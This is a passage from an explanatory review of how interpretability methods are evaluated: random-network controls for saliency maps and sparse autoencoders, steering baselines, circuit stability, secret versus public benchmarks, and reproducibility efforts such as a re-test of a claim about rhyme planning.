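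Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In another test, they compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on the weights or the labels. Both methods had done well on other metrics.

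A failed control can also mislead. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the weight test depends on the images. It used images that contained both a digit and another shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from its maps for a random network. In a photograph of a single object, even a map that only traces outlines will highlight the right object, so a good map can look like a useless one.

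### What SAEBench measures

Sparse autoencoders need controls even more, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. A sparse autoencoder approximates an internal vector *x* as a sum of feature directions:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here *d<sub>j</sub>* is the direction of feature *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is how active the feature is on this input. Training makes the sum as close to *x* as possible while keeping most *z<sub>j</sub>* at zero. Researchers hope that each direction then corresponds to one concept, but training does not guarantee this.

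Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, therefore combined eight kinds of evaluation. Four of them matter most here:

- Reconstruction measures how much of the variation in the internal vectors the sum reproduces.
- Automatic interpretability measures whether a language model can describe a feature well enough for a language model to predict, from the description alone, which texts activate it.
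- Sparse probing picks the features that best separate, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how well a simple classifier does with only those.
- RAVEL is the test with facts about cities that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also uses.

Other tests check whether switching off features can remove a model's knowledge of a topic or its reliance on a misleading association. All eight tests are proxies, and two groups of researchers have since examined what results the four main ones give when part of the system is random.

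### Interpretable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with three kinds of untrained copy: the model before its first training step, a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size, and a copy that kept only the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent words or parts of words).

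They also tested a case in which the score should fall sharply, giving the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that "cat" had no consistent meaning even within one text.

For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them. The model then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the scores with meaningless words were close to chance. On the smallest model, the untrained versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

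The features of the trained and randomised models differed more than their scores did. Random layers turn the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for a single word. In a late layer of one randomised model, a feature's top three examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". This feature is easy to describe, but it shows only that the text contained "Stark".

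Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each feature's activity spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, but not in the randomised models. They stress that they aren't claiming sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models, but their result means that a high average interpretability score doesn't show that the features came from training.

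The result may not hold for every kind of data or model. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which interpretability scores clearly distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones, and another study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. They tested three restricted versions:

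1. The frozen decoder has random feature directions that never change, while the encoder learns.
2. The frozen encoder responds to random patterns, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.
3. The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

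The table gives results for Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters. The rows come from different autoencoder designs and settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
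| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| RAVEL | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match fully-trained SAEs". This is fair for the soft-frozen version, but that version isn't very random. Its directions can learn a great deal, because each can stay within its limit and still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma's internal vectors typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

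The fully frozen versions are better controls, and they do clearly worse on reconstruction. Their RAVEL results are also weaker than they first appear in the table. The RAVEL score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that copies nothing would score about 0.5 by leaving everything unchanged. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 is only a third to a half of the trained autoencoder's.

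Sparse probing fares worst, because a completely random set of directions scored as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues note that an autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance. The test then selects the best match, so luck can raise the score, as it can for the top entry on a leaderboard.

Their experiment with artificial data makes a stronger case against reconstruction as a metric. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others, as in real models. Four autoencoder designs all reproduced about 71% of the variation, so their reconstruction scores didn't show which had found the most true features. One had found 43% of them, while the other three had found only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones.

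### AxBench and the simple baselines

Testing a method on a random network shows whether its score means anything, but someone choosing a tool also needs to know whether a simpler method works better. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) investigated this for steering. Steering changes a model's internal vectors while it generates text, so that the text moves towards a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with a sparse autoencoder, a researcher finds the feature for that concept and increases its activation.

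Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma-2 models. They drew the concepts from the published descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the score 0, as it would for an answer that only repeats the word "bridge".

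Steering too weakly has no effect and steering too strongly ruins the text. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, which avoids rewarding a strength that just happened to suit the first half.

The simplest baseline was a prompt asking the model to include the concept. Another baseline, difference in means, used 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. It subtracted the average internal vector of the second group from that of the first, then added the result to the model's internal vectors as the model wrote. Prompting beat every other method, and even difference in means beat the sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders also did poorly at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

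The comparison with difference in means isn't quite even, because that method learns from labelled examples, unlike the autoencoders. But prompting doesn't need labelled examples either. A researcher who wanted to steer a model towards a known concept therefore had little reason to use a sparse autoencoder the way Wu and colleagues did.

### Choosing better features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, replied that the poor results came partly from using the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to something in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next. Few features are both. For example, a feature in an early layer responds to the word "primary", but turning it up had no effect at first and then made the model repeat "school". A feature in a later layer hardly responded to the word "hair" in the input,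 but turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair.

They tell the two kinds apart with an output score. To compute it, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn up the feature and measure how much more likely the model becomes to produce the words associated with that feature. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labelled data. The table shows AxBench steering scores, out of 2, for the larger Gemma-2 model.

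| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned from labelled examples | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sparse autoencoder, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Sparse autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, high output scores only | 0.55 | 0.47 |

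Arad and colleagues describe this as an improvement by a factor of two to three. That is correct for their best result compared with the original, but part of the improvement appeared before they filtered out any features. At layer 31, their unfiltered score was 0.39, compared with the original 0.14, and this difference accounts for about three quarters of the total gain. Something else in their set-up must have helped, such as how they amplified the features. Filtering raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

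The filtered scores also seem to cover only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all 500. The retained concepts may be easier for every method, so a fair comparison would require scoring prompting and difference in means on the same subset.

Even so, the reply shows that the original autoencoder scores understated what the method can do. A baseline comparison can underrate a method that the researchers use badly, just as a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. But the best autoencoder result is still about half as good as prompting.

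More recent work also indicates that autoencoder features contain useful directions, but that researchers are still working out how to find them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought autoencoders close to LoRA on AxBench by using supervision to choose and label the features, which gives up some of the advantage of not needing labels. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour, which researchers commonly pick, are not the best ones for steering.

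### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the photographs. A scan measures thousands of spots, and testing 10,000 of them at the usual 5% threshold will produce about 500 false positives by chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for this.

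*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks, using a randomised network in place of the dead salmon. In the simplest demonstration, the paper tests a randomised version of the language model BERT on 300 sentences from film reviews and finds internal directions that correlate with whether a review is positive. A standard correction removes these correlations, but it can't remove effects that are far above chance and still no larger than those in a random network.

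The paper's remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate that has to beat explicit alternatives. A researcher runs the entire method on the trained network and then on *B* randomised copies. If *r* copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which just passes the 5% threshold.

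The paper applies this test to probes, using 100 randomised copies each time. Probes for sentiment in BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain the information, because a word's own vector already carries a lot of information about whether it is a noun, and random layers preserve it. The control separates this information, which the network received as input, from what the network computed.

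The choice of control therefore affects the answer. In a third test, the paper probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places and compared it with a version in which everything except the embeddings was randomised. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the trained layers did clearly better by the end of the network. Training made the layers more useful for predicting location, but most of the apparent map was already in the embeddings.

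Such controls take little compute for probes but can take much more for other methods. Each autoencoder in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one high-end processor, so training new ones on 20 randomised networks would take ten days. Shuffling labels or randomising a single layer takes less compute but is a narrower test.

The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them. That seems right, as long as the abstract doesn't present a hypothesis as a finding.

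### When two explanations fit equally well

An explanation can beat a random-network control without being the only possible explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a very small system. The input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

A circuit with only *A* reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one with only *B*. Both are as small as possible, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler explanation.

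A different kind of test does help. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 while the input is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* still predicts 0. The same test on *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*, which leaves the circuit that contains both. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations. Until someone finds them, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

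### How much circuits change from sample to sample

The circuit found by circuit discovery also depends on which examples the researcher happened to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a companion study to the dead salmon paper. They tested GPT-2 Small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 on three tasks: the Mary-and-John task, matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

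They first measured the exact importance of each edge in GPT-2 Small by patching it for each input. An edge's importance often varied across inputs by about half of its average. With the fast gradient-based estimates that most circuit methods rely on, the variation often exceeded the average.

Then they reran the whole discovery process on 100 resampled datasets. Each was the same size as the original and drawn from it at random with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same kind. The table shows averages over the models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, and overlap is the Jaccard similarity between two circuits' edges.

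| What changed | Circuit error | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled examples | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| New datasets | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts (two tasks only) | 0.15 | 0.80 |

An overlap of 0.56 means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Resampling may exaggerate the instability, because each resampled dataset leaves out about 37% of the original examples on average, and circuits from entirely new datasets agreed more closely.

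The choice of method mattered more than the choice of examples. On the date task with one Llama model, one variant of a popular method found a circuit of 28 edges with an error of 0.19, while another found a circuit of 10 edges with an error of 0.20. The reported overlap implies that the two circuits shared only three edges. They would be nearly tied on a leaderboard ranked by error, although they describe mostly different parts of the network.

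The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker because their circuits were poor. On that model, the circuits for the Mary-and-John task and for verbs disagreed with the full model on about 70% of inputs or more. It is less surprising that different methods find different circuits when the circuits are poor.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. They studied one family of methods, but it includes the gradient-based estimates that the winning ensemble used in the 2025 competition. Discarding edges with unstable contributions improved the results in that competition, which fits their account.

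### What a small lead is worth

Méloux and colleagues didn't study leaderboards, but their figures give a rough idea of how large a lead has to be to be meaningful. The circuit error typically varied by about 5 percentage points between resampled datasets and 3 points between new ones. If two methods vary independently by that much, the difference between them varies by 4 to 8 points. A lead of 2 points on one dataset would be weak evidence of which method would win on the next.

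These figures average over very different models and tasks, and they don't carry over directly to the metrics of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. But some leads on that benchmark are small. On GPT-2 Small, for example, the winning ensemble's private CPR was less than 2% above the strongest baseline's. If CPR varied by 2% depending on the examples used to find the circuit, this lead would be smaller than that variation.

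A larger test set wouldn't fully solve this. It would show more precisely whether one submitted circuit is better than another. But whether a method finds better circuits also depends on the data used for the search, and a leaderboard that scores one circuit per method doesn't measure that effect.

Researchers can check such a claim by running both methods on the same 100 resampled datasets and counting how often each one wins. If the new method wins on 95, even a one-point lead probably reflects a real advantage. If it wins on 60, slightly different examples could easily have reversed the ranking.

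## Secret tests, open code and independent replication

A secret test set is hard to overfit to, but outsiders can't check the resulting scores. For example, several baselines in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had a much lower CPR on the private AI2 Reasoning Challenge questions than on the public ones, and other researchers couldn't rerun the private calculation to find out why.

Publishing the test set solves this problem by letting anyone verify a score, but it also lets anyone tune a method on the same examples until it scores well. Organisers can avoid much of this conflict by hiding only the test items, and only until the final ranking is done. Some claims also need replication by researchers who weren't involved in the original work, because even a perfectly run ranking can't show whether a result holds for other models.

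### The argument for competitions

The case for secrecy comes in its strictest form from *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper by D. Sculley and colleagues at Kaggle. It concerns generative AI in general, and its argument has five steps:

1. People want to know how well a model handles tasks that are new to it, so test items must not resemble anything in its training data.
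2. Language models train on so much text that leakage, which gives a model information about the test that it shouldn't have, is the biggest threat to a score.
3. A test should count as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network.
4. A fixed, published benchmark therefore can't stay trustworthy, and where reproducibility conflicts with robustness, robustness should win.
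5. Competitions test many entries at once on new tasks, so the field should treat them as its gold standard.

There is good evidence that leakage is common. Sculley and colleagues report finding detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets in every major language model they tested. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of the ten recent ones.

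Careful organisers can leak answers too. In a Kaggle contest on detecting alien radio signals, the hosts added artificial signals to real recordings. They had generated the signals at a lower numerical precision than the recordings, and the resulting tiny difference in the averages revealed the answers. In another contest, some teams found a research paper describing the hidden earthquake data.

However, leakage matters less for most interpretability methods than for language models, because featurizers and attribution methods are not pretrained on internet text that might contain the test answers. The inflated scores in the earlier sections mostly had other causes, such as metrics that reward the wrong thing, and a leak-proof test would not have removed them. Leakage becomes a serious concern when the method includes a language model, for instance to write descriptions of features.

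The rule that one exposure ruins a test is simple and safe, but it means a test is used up as soon as someone runs it on a model that is available only through its company's servers, because the company receives the questions. Kaggle avoids this by running submitted models on an isolated machine without network access, which requires companies to hand over their models. A less drastic option is to allow some exposure and measure its effect. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard publishes half of its test set, so a model that does much better on that half than on the private half has probably learned from the published questions.

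Organisers don't have to choose permanently between robustness and reproducibility, since they can publish a test after they stop using it. Sculley and colleagues note that organisers who regularly refresh a benchmark's questions can release the older ones. They also describe parallel work by many teams as "a form of real-time reproduction of results". But the teams submit different methods, so one team's success doesn't confirm another's.

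Their best proposal is to test entries on data that doesn't exist until after the teams submit. In the CAFA 5 contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that no laboratory had yet worked out, and the hosts scored the predictions months later against newly published findings. The White-Box Estimation Challenge uses fresh networks for the same purpose. The hosts of a circuit benchmark could also generate new sentences after the deadline, but they would still have to use a proxy metric, because no laboratory will later publish the correct circuit.

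This is also the main gap in the claim that competitions are a gold standard. Sculley and colleagues say that hosts have strong incentives to choose good metrics. They give the example of a contest to predict the stability of mRNA vaccines, where the winning models also worked on longer molecules than those in the contest. Its hosts could check predictions in a laboratory. Organisers of interpretability competitions have the same incentives, but they usually have no comparable measurement to check explanations against.

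Another objection is that a deadline shuts out later ideas. Sculley and colleagues reply that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest rarely beats the best one, so the contestants must already have extracted nearly everything from the data. But this only shows that the existing entries have little to add to each other. Kaggle also makes money from competitions, so its staff have an interest in the conclusion.

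### Hiding the content and publishing the design

Truong and colleagues seek a compromise between secrecy and openness by dividing a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for marking an answer and the formula that combines the marks into a score. The design is the account of what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does. They recommend publishing the whole design but keeping the content private and changing it regularly.

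They ran no experiments. Their argument for hiding content comes from economic models of people who adapt to the rules others judge them by. In one of these, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an organiser announces two possible ways of weighting several performance measures and picks one at random. The organisers of the circuit track could similarly announce that they will rank by either CPR or CMD and decide after the deadline. A cautious team would then have to work on both, whereas it could put all its effort into CPR if it knew the ranking would use that measure.

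In the model, this can work better than any fully open scheme if the entrants dislike risk and know better than the organiser which measures suit them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions. If working towards the metric improves a method instead of just raising its score, openness can be better.

Their five case studies show how existing tests divide the two parts:

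| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admissions test | Secret questions | Published specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Made for people, who can't memorise and share questions as easily as AI systems |
| Face recognition tests by NIST, a US government institute | Secret images | Published protocols and detailed error reports | Outsiders see little of the specific tasks |
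| SEAL, by the company Scale AI | Secret questions | Broad categories public, details hidden | The company also supplies training data to AI developers |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors | Public ranking rule and logs | Companies could test privately and publish selectively |
| HELM, from Stanford | Everything public | Everything public | Models can train on the questions |

The proposal's weak point is that it treats the scoring formula as content. Truong and colleagues criticise Chatbot Arena for its fixed, public formula, because companies can optimise for it. But they also say that scoring criteria must be transparent, and praise HELM for publishing its scoring scripts.

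The evidence from interpretability favours publishing a metric's formula. Hsia and colleagues could show how to game the ERASER metrics because they knew how the metrics worked. If the formulas had been secret, the wrapper would have been harder to build, but the metrics would have been just as bad and fewer people would have known. Hiding only the weights given to two public metrics, as in the economic model, is less harmful because outsiders can still examine both metrics.

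### What can be public while the test is secret

Organisers can publish the evaluation code and metric definitions from the start. Outsiders can then run the code on their own examples and look for errors. But entrants can also exploit those errors, as they did in the White-Box Estimation Challenge.

Organisers should also publish the baselines' scores on the private test set. Listing them all beside the entries' scores would have exposed the apparent mix of private and public scores in the 2025 circuit competition's findings. Organisers should be more careful with baseline outputs on individual hidden items, because those can reveal the items or their answers. They can safely publish such outputs for the public set.

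Organisers can release submitted artefacts, such as circuits and featurizers, as soon as the contest closes. Other researchers can then run controls that the organisers didn't think of.

The last step is to release the test set once it is no longer used for scoring. Anyone can then recompute the final scores, although the organisers need a new test for the next round. The organisers could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test set at the start, to prove later that they didn't change it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data contains.

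However, open definitions won't make researchers agree on an explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, using the same metric for every analysis reduced the share of conflicting pairs only from 73% to 59%. The metric mattered more than any other single choice, but the other choices together caused most of the disagreement.

### Scores, artefacts or runnable code

How much the organisers themselves can verify depends on what entrants hand in:

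| Form of entry | Example | What organisers can verify | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | A paper that reports its own results | Whether the numbers are possible | Whether they are correct |
| Artefacts | Circuits in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | The score on hidden data | Whether the method would produce the artefact again, and at what cost |
| Runnable code | Programs in the White-Box Estimation Challenge | The score, the cost and the behaviour on new networks | How many variants the team tried first |

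Training code is especially useful for controls. An organiser can use it to find out what the same training procedure would achieve on an untrained network, which they can't do with only a finished featurizer.

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposed a platform of this kind for methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. Entrants download training data, a trained model and a template, then upload their method's code. The platform runs the code in a container, which separates it from the rest of the computer, and gives it the model and the hidden test images. The platform then compares the highlighted pixels with the correct ones.

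Clark and colleagues made the images themselves, so they know which pixels an explanation should highlight. In the simplest task, each image contains either a T-shaped block near the top left or an L-shaped block near the bottom right, on a noisy background. A network learns to tell the two classes apart, and the right pixels are the places where the shapes can appear. One metric is the share of all importance that a method assigns to those pixels. According to Clark and colleagues, popular methods often struggle to beat random highlighting on tests like these.

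A program could get a perfect score here without explaining anything. It could ignore the network and mark the two places where the shapes appear, which an entrant can see in the training data. Hiding the test images wouldn't prevent this. But because the platform has the code, its operators could detect such a program by running it on a network with random weights and checking whether it still marked the shapes. Clark and colleagues don't describe such a check.

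The platform also can't measure whether the network uses the right pixels. A network may rely on only part of a shape, and the 70% metric allows for that. The network may also use background pixels to estimate the noise and subtract it from the shape. An explanation that highlights those pixels describes the network correctly but loses points. Clark and colleagues penalize such highlights on purpose because they can mislead users, but the score then measures something other than faithfulness.

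Running strangers' code is also risky. In the 2024 prototype, the same container runs the entrant's code and calculates the score, so the code might be able to read the answers. A safer design would pass only the finished highlights to a second container that holds the answers. Clark and colleagues listed upload and network security as future work.

### The BlackboxNLP 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

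A year after its circuit competition, the BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to re-test published results instead of competing for a score. The announcement (BlackboxNLP, 2026) lists no particular papers to re-test, so entrants chose their own. It cites seven works as background, including "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" and the reply by Arad and colleagues on steering with sparse autoencoders.

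A submission had to re-examine a paper in at least one of four ways:

- Strengthen the baselines, for example by adding random ones or tuning the existing ones properly.
- Remove parts of the method, using the original code, to see which parts produce the result.
- Try the method on other models, tasks or software.
- Measure the outcome differently, for instance with other metrics or with human users.

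The workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) limits these papers to six pages and encourages random baselines, effect sizes and tests on new data. It also welcomes negative results, which the organisers note are usually hard to publish.

Submissions closed at the end of July, and authors were due to hear about acceptance in September. The workshop will take place in Budapest on 28 October 2026, alongside the EMNLP conference. As of early October, BlackboxNLP doesn't appear to have published a programme, proceedings or findings, so outsiders can't yet tell how many results held up.

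### Re-testing a claim about planned rhymes

The preprint *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) already shows what such a re-test can look like. Jacopin says he wrote it for a reproducibility track, and its themes match those of the BlackboxNLP challenge. Whether the workshop accepted it is not public.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made the original claim in a study of how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". They reported that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed those features and added one for "green", the final word changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. They concluded that the model had planned its rhyme.

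Outsiders can't fully repeat this experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model or the tool that extracted the features. Jacopin therefore tried a similar intervention on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using six publicly available cross-layer transcoders. These transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, and their features can act on several layers. He tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

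Part of the claim held, because the intervention worked at just one position in all seven combinations. But that position was at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyme or one step earlier, rather than at the line break. An intervention there can influence the next word directly, so it can work even if the model has no plan. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the end, though it was much weaker. A peak at one position is therefore not by itself evidence of planning.

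Jacopin then let the models write a whole line after intervening at the line break, which is closer to the original experiment. On one model, the inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line's rhyme didn't change to match it. In one typical result, the inserted word was "around" and the model wrote "Around the beach he soon found out," which still ended on the poem's own rhyme.

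In a further test that used no features, Jacopin copied the complete internal state at the line break from one poem to another that differed only in the last word of the third line. The rhyme changed to match the first poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that chance could explain. The test could have detected a true rate of about 1.4%. It covered only one model, because the others didn't rhyme reliably enough.

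These results don't refute the original finding, and Jacopin doesn't claim that they do. By his estimate, Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models he tested, and he had to find the features differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that planning becomes stronger with size among open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although even the large ones seldom planned far ahead in rhymes. Still, it would be too broad to claim that language models in general plan their rhymes at the line break.

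### What the re-test shows about scoring

The study also shows benchmark designers how much a result can depend on the counting rule. Jacopin had committed in advance to count lines that ended in the inserted word's rhyme group. By that count, the intervention raised the total from 21 to 38 of 720 lines on one model. But some lines both began and ended with the inserted word, and others repeated it. When he counted only lines that had taken on the new rhyme without containing the word, the number fell from 20 to 0. He labels this recount exploratory and publishes the results under all six ways of counting so that readers can choose.

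The unit of measurement mattered just as much. In one combination, the intervention raised the target word's probability to only 0.9%, but this was a 33,860-fold increase because the probability had started close to zero. With a different feature for the same rhyme, the factor was 3.5. A leaderboard that ranked methods by this factor would reward lucky choices of feature.

Jacopin also found an error in his own earlier work, which had described a similar experiment as a replication of the Anthropic result. The old code read the wrong internal vector, which made rhyme features appear active at the end of the prompt. With the right vector, their activity was exactly zero. Publishing code makes it possible to find such errors, but only if someone checks it.

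### Who does the replications

Few researchers volunteer for this work. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that a similar challenge at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 drew 173 submissions, though the conference accepted 1,427 papers. It also cites a reproducibility rate of 85% when the original authors help, but if a replication needs their help, the published description was probably incomplete.

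*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth round of an older programme in which teams repeat published evaluations of language technology. Its format is more fixed than that of the BlackboxNLP challenge, which makes replications easier to compare. The BlackboxNLP challenge lets researchers choose which claims to test, so they can pick the ones they doubt most.

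Better tools may make replication easier. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) present open software that combines the usual steps of an interpretability experiment, and they used it to reproduce two established studies. AI systems may eventually do some of the work. *Mechanist* (2026) gave such systems the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers, but not the paper or its code, and assessed how well they tested the claim. This set-up is sensible, but leakage is a concern because the paper may have been in a language model's training data.

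### Which safeguard helps with which problem

The table below compares six safeguards against five ways a score can become too high. It leaves out claims that go beyond the models and tasks tested. Of the six safeguards, only replication on other models or tasks addresses such claims directly.

| Safeguard | Repeated use of the test set | Luck among close entries | Metric rewards the wrong thing | Entry supplies the answer itself | Loophole in the scoring code |
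|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Reduces: each score still reveals a little | Misses: a small secret set is as noisy as a small public one | Misses: the same metric applies | Reduces: can expose memorised answers, but not general rules | Misses: the trick works on any data |
| Submission limit | Reduces: teams get fewer scores to learn from | Reduces: each team has fewer tries, but many teams can enter | Misses: teams can optimise the metric on public data | Misses: one submission is enough | Misses: one submission is enough |
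| Fresh instances after the deadline | Prevents: nobody can have adapted to them | Reduces: organisers can generate more items, but some luck remains | Misses: the same metric applies | Reduces: can expose memorised answers, but not general rules | Misses: the trick works on any data |
| Open evaluator | Misses: teams can still tune to the scores | Misses: correct code can't remove chance | Reduces: outsiders can show how to game the metric | Misses: the code can work as intended and still accept the entry | Reduces: outsiders can report errors, but also exploit them |
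| Required controls | Misses: a tuned entry can still beat a random network | Misses: beating a random network says nothing about a narrow lead over a rival | Reduces: shows when a random network scores just as well | Reduces: exposes entries that also succeed on untrained networks | Misses: the controls run through the same code |
| Independent replication | Prevents, if it uses new data | Reduces: a lucky lead tends to shrink in a second test | Reduces, if it adds other metrics | Reduces, if it adds the missing controls | Reduces: separately written code is unlikely to have the same error |
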